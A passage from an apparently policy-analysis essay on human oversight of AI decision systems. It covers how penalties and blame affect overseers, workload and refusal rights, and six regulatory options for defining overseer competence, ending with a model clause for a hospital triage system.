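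With Bauer's figures for England, the tipping point is 1.77 times the loss. Expectations that start above it rise to 4, and those that start below it fall to 1. If insurers stop covering AI errors for long enough, firms can no longer afford credible promises, and expectations can fall below the tipping point and may stay there after insurance returns.

In this model, larger penalties on companies support oversight and never become large enough to undermine it, partly because the model has no overseer who might respond badly to pressure. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human oversight as a protected interest. The English maximum of 4 comes from one dispute about default interest, and other plausible inputs move the tipping point to between about 1.6 and 2.2. Computer-checked proofs confirm that the core logic follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions about courts could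 be wrong. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, which the paper declares as an interest.

### What personal blame does to judgment

Penalties on individuals can make oversight worse if they punish one kind of mistake more than the other. In the earlier signal-detection example, an official reviews 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose that leaving a wrong flag in place does four times as much harm as clearing a correct one. The rows below differ only in the official's threshold for overriding the system.

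| What the official fears | Wrong flags cleared | Correct flags cleared by mistake | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes, in proportion to the harm | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 250 |
| Both mistakes equally | 25 of 100 | 13 of 900 | 313 |
| Leaving a wrong flag, 40 times as much as clearing a correct one | 96 of 100 | 523 of 900 | 539 |

Total harm counts four units for each wrong flag left in place and one for each correct flag cleared. If an agency punishes both mistakes equally, the official accepts far too many wrong flags. An official who is extremely afraid of missing a wrong flag clears more than half of the correct ones, which does even more harm.

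The figures are invented, and real officials will not calculate like this. But the danger in the second row may be the more common one, because officials are easier to blame for a bad override than for accepting the system's output. The mock-juror results for doctors who rejected standard advice support this. Employers should therefore be careful about disciplining staff for individual overrides that turn out badly.

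### Can a qualification protect its holder?

Licensed professions have used their status to resist employers as well as to satisfy regulators. Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the flight and may break other rules to the extent an emergency requires. Nuclear rules similarly let staff depart from a plant's licence conditions to protect the public in an emergency, if a licensed senior operator approves.

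Nurses in Texas have a right that would suit AI overseers better, since few overseers face emergencies. A nurse who believes an assignment would endanger patients can invoke "safe harbor" and ask for a review by other nurses. If the nurse acts in good faith, the employer may not retaliate, and the licensing board may not discipline the nurse for accepting the assignment while the review is under way. To get this protection, the nurse must object in advance, when the employer can still change the staffing.

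A similar right could help the benefits official. Suppose the official passed an assessment at 100 files a day and the manager now wants 200. A recognised qualification could entitle the official to refuse the extra files, or to record an objection that makes the agency responsible for errors caused by the pace. It could also entitle the official to suspend the tool after a run of strange flags and demand the provider's help before restarting it. In Tempe, such a right might have let test drivers refuse to work alone, though nobody can know whether Vasquez would have used it.

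These rights come from the law or a contract, not from a private course's certificate. EU law already protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act, but refusing an unsafe workload is different from reporting a breach, and the workload may not break any rule. A right to refuse also does little to protect people who are easy to replace. Many nurses are hard to replace, but an agency might find another caseworker within a week.

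An overseer who has the right to stop the system but doesn't use it could even end up worse off than one without that right. After an accident, the employer's lawyer would ask why a qualified person who was free to stop the system had let it run. Building limits into the software would be safer because it wouldn't rely on the overseer's courage. If the official's certificate covers 100 files a day, the agency's software could stop assigning files at 100, and a manager who wanted more would have to sign for the change.

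## How could a regulation define overseer competence?

Somebody has to define a qualification before it can entitle an overseer to refuse excess work or serve as evidence that an employer took care. Legislators could leave the definition to the deployer, rely on an existing professional licence, or authorise people for one named system. They could also create a general exam and licence, measure overseers' results at work, or certify the whole organisation.

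To compare these six options, imagine a hospital whose emergency department uses an AI system to rank arriving patients by urgency. At night, one nurse oversees the ranking and can move patients up or down the queue or go back to ranking them by hand. The most dangerous mistake is to leave a seriously ill patient waiting behind people who could safely wait longer.

### An open standard

Under Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, the hospital would decide what competence was "necessary", what counted as proof of it and when the nurse needed a refresher. A regulator or court might examine these choices only after something had gone wrong. This approach is cheap and lets the hospital fit the training to the job, but a careless hospital could appoint the nurse first and then define competence as whatever the nurse already knew.

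Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, similarly requires the private plans that run much of it to have an individual with "appropriate expertise" make any decision to refuse care. The rule does not mention automation. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, notes that "individual" implies a human but does not explicitly stop software from refusing care. The report recommends guidance to make clear that a qualified person must review every refusal.

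Some states and plans told MACPAC that they hesitated to adopt automation because later federal rules might force them to rebuild their systems. An open standard can therefore also discourage adoption, mostly among cautious organisations.

### A medical licence

California relies on a professional licence. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

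State boards grant and withdraw the licences, while the insurer decides which professional is competent for a particular request. Regulators can inspect the software, survey insurers on site and fine them for each failure. When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the treating provider the reviewer's name and direct telephone number, so that a provider who disagrees can call the reviewer.

Other states have similar rules. By December 2025, six states required a human to review all adverse decisions, according to MACPAC. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that Illinois requires a "clinical peer" for refusals based on medical necessity. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that Georgia will require a review involving a clinical peer starting in January 2027. These laws protect fewer people than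 they seem to, because most workers with employer insurance are in self-funded plans, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules.

A medical licence shows that its holder can judge whether a patient needs a treatment. Without that ability, a reviewer will struggle to recognise a wrong refusal. But a licence does not show that the holder knows where a particular tool fails, or will reject a wrong answer that the tool presents confidently. SB 1120 requires insurers to review the tool's performance periodically but does not require a test of the reviewer on either point. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the licence requirement without adding such a test.

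A regulator also cannot tell from a licence how carefully its holder reads. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged tests that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Cigna called it "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system sped up payment for routine screenings.

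Completing 300,000 reviews takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or the full-time work of about 78 doctors for two months. An insurer that meets the licence rule only formally can avoid paying for nearly all of that work.

Requiring a licence would not have prevented this, because the people signing were doctors. SB 1120's duty to consider each patient's history might have, since that requires opening the file. The duty specifies what reviewers must do rather than what qualifications they need, and an inspector can check compliance against computer logs. In 2025 a US federal judge let part of a proposed class action over Cigna's obligations to its customers proceed, citing the company's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*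 (2025).

No study has compared how often wrongful refusals happen with and without automation, so it is unclear whether these laws prevent them. MACPAC cites a Senate investigation that found one insurer's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% to 22.7% in two years as it introduced automation. That is worrying, but it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

### Authorisation for one system

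A hospital could authorise each nurse to oversee only its own AI triage system, much as a reactor operator's licence covers one plant. Nurses would qualify by passing a test on past cases whose true urgency doctors have since established. The authorisation would lapse after a major update to the system, or if the nurse was away for a long time or repeatedly missed the system's errors.

Suppose the test has 200 cases. Two senior clinicians who spend five minutes each on every case would need about 33 hours between them to agree on the answers. If 30 nurses then take three minutes per case, the testing uses 300 hours. A hospital with only three nurses would spend the same 33 hours on the answers but only 30 on the testing. A shared bank of cases with agreed answers would therefore save the smaller hospital roughly half of its staff time and the larger one only about a tenth.

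The hospital could game this rule by choosing easy cases or letting nurses see them beforehand. A regulator could make that harder by holding some of the cases itself. The provider should supply examples of known errors but not grade the nurses, because a high failure rate would make its product harder to sell.

### A general licence for AI users

One proposal published online calls for an "AI Driver's Licence". Anyone who uses an advanced AI system would have to take a course on safety and ethics and pass an exam. The proposal suggests using the EU AI Act's high-risk category to decide which systems require a licence, so the triage nurse would need one. An international body such as the standards organisation ISO would set the requirements, and independent organisations audited by governments would issue the licences. Companies that offer advanced systems would have to check that their users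 were licensed.

The course and exam would take each user an estimated five to 12 hours. For a million users, that is 2,800 to 6,700 years of full-time work. The proposal has a single class of licence and no background check. Licences would normally be permanent, although the proposal says an expiry date might be wise if AI changes quickly.

The main aim is to reduce misuse and mistakes by organisations, and a short course could teach people not to paste patient records into a public chatbot. Such a course is less suited to testing overseers, because their jobs differ too much for one exam. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that supervising an autonomous vehicle may require staying alert for long periods, while hiring and credit decisions may call for training in moral reasoning.

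The licence could also be too easy to obtain. Its supporters expect the cheapest and most convenient licences to be the most successful, which gives issuers a reason to make the exam easy. If the exam were online and unsupervised, people could also easily pass it with the help of an AI system.

A critic of the proposal objected that the state ultimately enforces any licence by force, and that the people in charge would not be good at their job. The critic predicted that the licence would come to demand obedience to arbitrary rules instead of expertise, and that companies would use it to keep out competitors. The point about force applies to driving licences too, so it is no reason to think this licence is a bad one. The worry about arbitrary rules is more serious, because even the visual-field limits for drivers lack a clear scientific basis after decades of use, and nobody has yet shown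 what an exam for AI users should contain.

Existing professions can benefit from licence rules. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored SB 1120, and the bill had no opposition when it went to an Assembly committee, according to the California State Senate. Legislators should be wary when the profession that would get the work asks for the rule, though that doesn't make the law bad for patients.

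### What licensing does to quality, prices and entry

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) measured some of these effects by comparing occupations that some states license and others do not. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but neighbouring Wisconsin does not.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of licensing an occupation |
|---|---|
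| Average wages | 15% higher |
| Hours per worker | 3% higher |
| Employment | 29% lower |
| Average schooling | About 0.4 years longer |
| Total benefit to workers and customers | About 12% lower |

Customers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which suggests that they thought it was better, but the extra amount they were willing to pay covered only 80% of the price increase. Workers bore about 70% of the overall loss, mostly because their higher wages did not fully compensate them for the training the licence required.

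A similar fall in employment could defeat the purpose of licensing overseers. If a benefits agency's 1,000 officials became 710, each working 3% more hours, total working time would fall by 27%. If the number of flags stayed the same, an official who used to review 200 in eight hours would have to review about 273, with about 1 minute 45 seconds for each. Overseers may not respond as dental assistants do, but a legislator should at least consider who will review the files of those who leave.

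When legislators create a new licence, they often exempt people already doing the job. Kleiner and Soltas note that the costs then fall on later entrants, which helps explain why existing workers often support licensing. For AI oversight, such an exemption would leave everyone now doing the work untested.

The 12% loss may overstate the harm of licensing overseers because it comes from a model in which customers value training correctly and work does not affect third parties. Patients in an emergency department neither choose the triage nurse nor know whether the nurse has missed an error. The results also provide little evidence about occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, where the benefits of licensing appear to be larger.

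Results differ across studies of particular occupations. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, used data from a large website for home improvement services. Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more demand or higher customer satisfaction. Customers also paid more attention to reviews than to whether the website had verified a licence. However, satisfaction ratings may miss safety problems, since customers may not know about hazards such as dangerous wiring.

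Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) measured safety directly in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and the researchers used these differences to find that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. They call this the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health.

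The triage nurse is more like the midwife than the decorator, because patients cannot easily judge the work and a mistake can kill. But a midwifery licence could require training that evidently saved lives. Until somebody finds training that makes overseers better at catching errors, licensing them would probably bring the drawbacks of licensing without much of the benefit.

### Measured performance at work

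A regulation could require results instead of a certificate. The hospital would record how many wrong rankings each nurse corrected and how many correct ones they changed by mistake, and retrain or reassign anyone whose results fell below a set level. There would be no renewal date, because the hospital would record results continuously.

Suppose 60 patients arrive each night and the system ranks one in 50 too low. The nurse would see about 1.2 errors a night, so seeing 96 would take 80 nights, or nearly seven months at 12 nights a month. Seeded errors would speed this up, but an invented patient in a live emergency queue could distract the nurse from a real one. The hospital would have to use recorded cases in quiet hours, when the nurse has more time to think than during a rush.

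The main expense would be finding the errors that everyone missed, since a doctor would have to recheck a sample of patients. The hospital could make its results look better by counting only errors that led to complaints. A new nurse has no record, so this rule also needs an entry test or a period of supervised work.

### Certification of the organisation

An airline needs a certificate for its whole operation as well as licensed pilots. A regulator could likewise certify a hospital's oversight arrangements after inspecting its staffing, software and results, and suspend the certificate if these got worse.

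This would suit problems that no individual can see. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into people who correct single outputs, people who watch for patterns and redesign the system, and people who enforce legal duties. MACPAC heard that a coding error in one state's algorithm had led to many people being refused care. Such an error, like drift in a medical tool, is easier to spot in aggregate data than in single cases.

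Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for recording who monitors what and who may intervene. When they applied it to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the oversight to the other. An inspector could use the template to find such gaps, but it has the same weakness as any checklist.

An overall average can also hide one shift's poor performance. Suppose a hospital's day staff catch 90% of 800 errors a year and its night staff catch 50% of another 200. The hospital catches 82% overall and would meet a minimum of 80%, although patients at night are much less protected. A separate minimum for each shift would prevent this. Small organisations might also struggle with the paperwork, since MACPAC was told that smaller health systems may lack the expertise and money to oversee automation well.

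### Six rules for one night shift

| Rule | Who decides | Proof that the nurse is competent | Renewal or withdrawal | Main cost | How a hospital could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard | Hospital | Whatever the hospital keeps on file | No set date | Legal uncertainty | Define competence to fit the staff it has |
| Professional licence | Nursing board | Nursing licence | Board renews it, and may never hear of missed AI errors | Clinicians' time | Have a licensed nurse approve rankings without reading them |
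| Authorisation for one system | Hospital, under a regulator's criteria | Test on past triage cases | Lapses after a major update or long absence | About 10 hours of testing per nurse | Choose easy cases |
| General exam and licence | State or approved issuer | Exam on AI in general | Every few years, or never | Course and exam for every user | Send staff to the most lenient issuer |
| Measured performance | Hospital, with audits by a regulator | Errors caught and correct rankings changed | Continuous | Finding missed errors | Leave errors undiscovered |
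| Certified organisation | Regulator or independent auditor | Results and staffing of the whole department | Periodic inspection | Records and audits | Let good day shifts hide bad nights |

A nursing licence is a sensible minimum here, because the nurse has to recognise a sick patient however the system ranks that patient. The hospital should also authorise nurses for this particular system and track their results on each shift.

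The general licence would add the least, because a course on AI ethics does not help anyone notice that a patient with chest pain is too far down the queue.

### A model clause

The following clause combines the most useful parts of these rules. Its figures are starting points for argument.

1. The deployer must list the overseer's tasks, the system errors to look for, and how quickly the overseer must act.
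2. Before working alone, the overseer must decide at least 200 realistic cases at normal working pace, including correct and incorrect outputs. At the system's ordinary error rate, the overseer's corrections must prevent more harm than their mistaken changes cause. The deployer must send the regulator the results and explain how it weighed the harms.
3. The overseer may change an output or stop the system without asking permission. The deployer must provide a safe way to continue without the system, and may not punish an override made in good faith.
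4. The overseer may not have to work faster than in the assessment. When demand exceeds that pace, the deployer must call in a second qualified person.
5. The deployer must assess disabled overseers with the equipment and adjustments they will use at work. It may exclude someone on medical grounds only if an individual assessment shows that no reasonable accommodation would make the work safe.
6. The overseer must pass a new assessment once updates have together changed more than 2% of the system's outputs on a fixed set of past cases. Until then, a second person must check the overseer's decisions.

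A list of tasks and errors covers only the errors somebody already knows about. A nurse who is assessed on the list may stop looking for other errors. The deployer can add new errors to the list as staff report them, but the list will not have protected the first patients affected.

The performance minimum depends on how the deployer weighs harms. Suppose the nurse's test contains 40 wrong rankings and 160 correct ones, and the nurse corrects 30 of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 16 of the correct ones. Among 1,000 real patients, of whom the system ranks 20 too low, the nurse would make 15 useful corrections and 98 mistaken changes at the same rates. If leaving a sick patient ranked too low does ten times as much harm as a mistaken change, the nurse prevents 150 units of harm, causes 98, and passes. If it does only five times as much, the nurse prevents 75 units and fails. A hospital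 short of nurses would be tempted to choose ten. A regulator could set the ratio itself, but clinicians would disagree about what it should be.

Letting a nurse stop the system without permission could hurt patients when the system is right and the nurse is wrong. Ranking patients by hand may also be slower on a crowded night. But requiring permission first would be dangerous if the system had failed, so it would be better for the nurse to tell a senior doctor immediately after stopping it. Protecting nurses who override the system in good faith may also shelter poor judgment, although the hospital could still retrain a nurse whose overrides were usually wrong.

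A workload limit is hardest to keep when the hospital is busiest, which is also when it matters most, because the hospital cannot tell ambulances to wait. Keeping a second nurse on call every night would be expensive, and a hospital that could not find one would break the rule on every busy night. Staff might then stop recording how many patients they handled. Regulators could discourage this by treating hospitals that report the problem and call for help more leniently than those that hide it.

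The most serious objection to accommodation is that patients bear the risk if an individual assessment is too generous. The clause also puts the burden of proof on the hospital, but it does not lower the required accuracy or allow more time to attend to a patient. If the concern is a sudden collapse, approval on the condition that a second person is on duty may resolve it.

Hospitals might delay updates that fix dangerous errors to avoid re-testing, since repeating the full test would take 30 nurses 300 hours in total. A shorter test of 40 cases, chosen from those where the ranking changed, would take 60 hours. It would measure each nurse's overall ability less well, but it would show whether they had noticed the changes.
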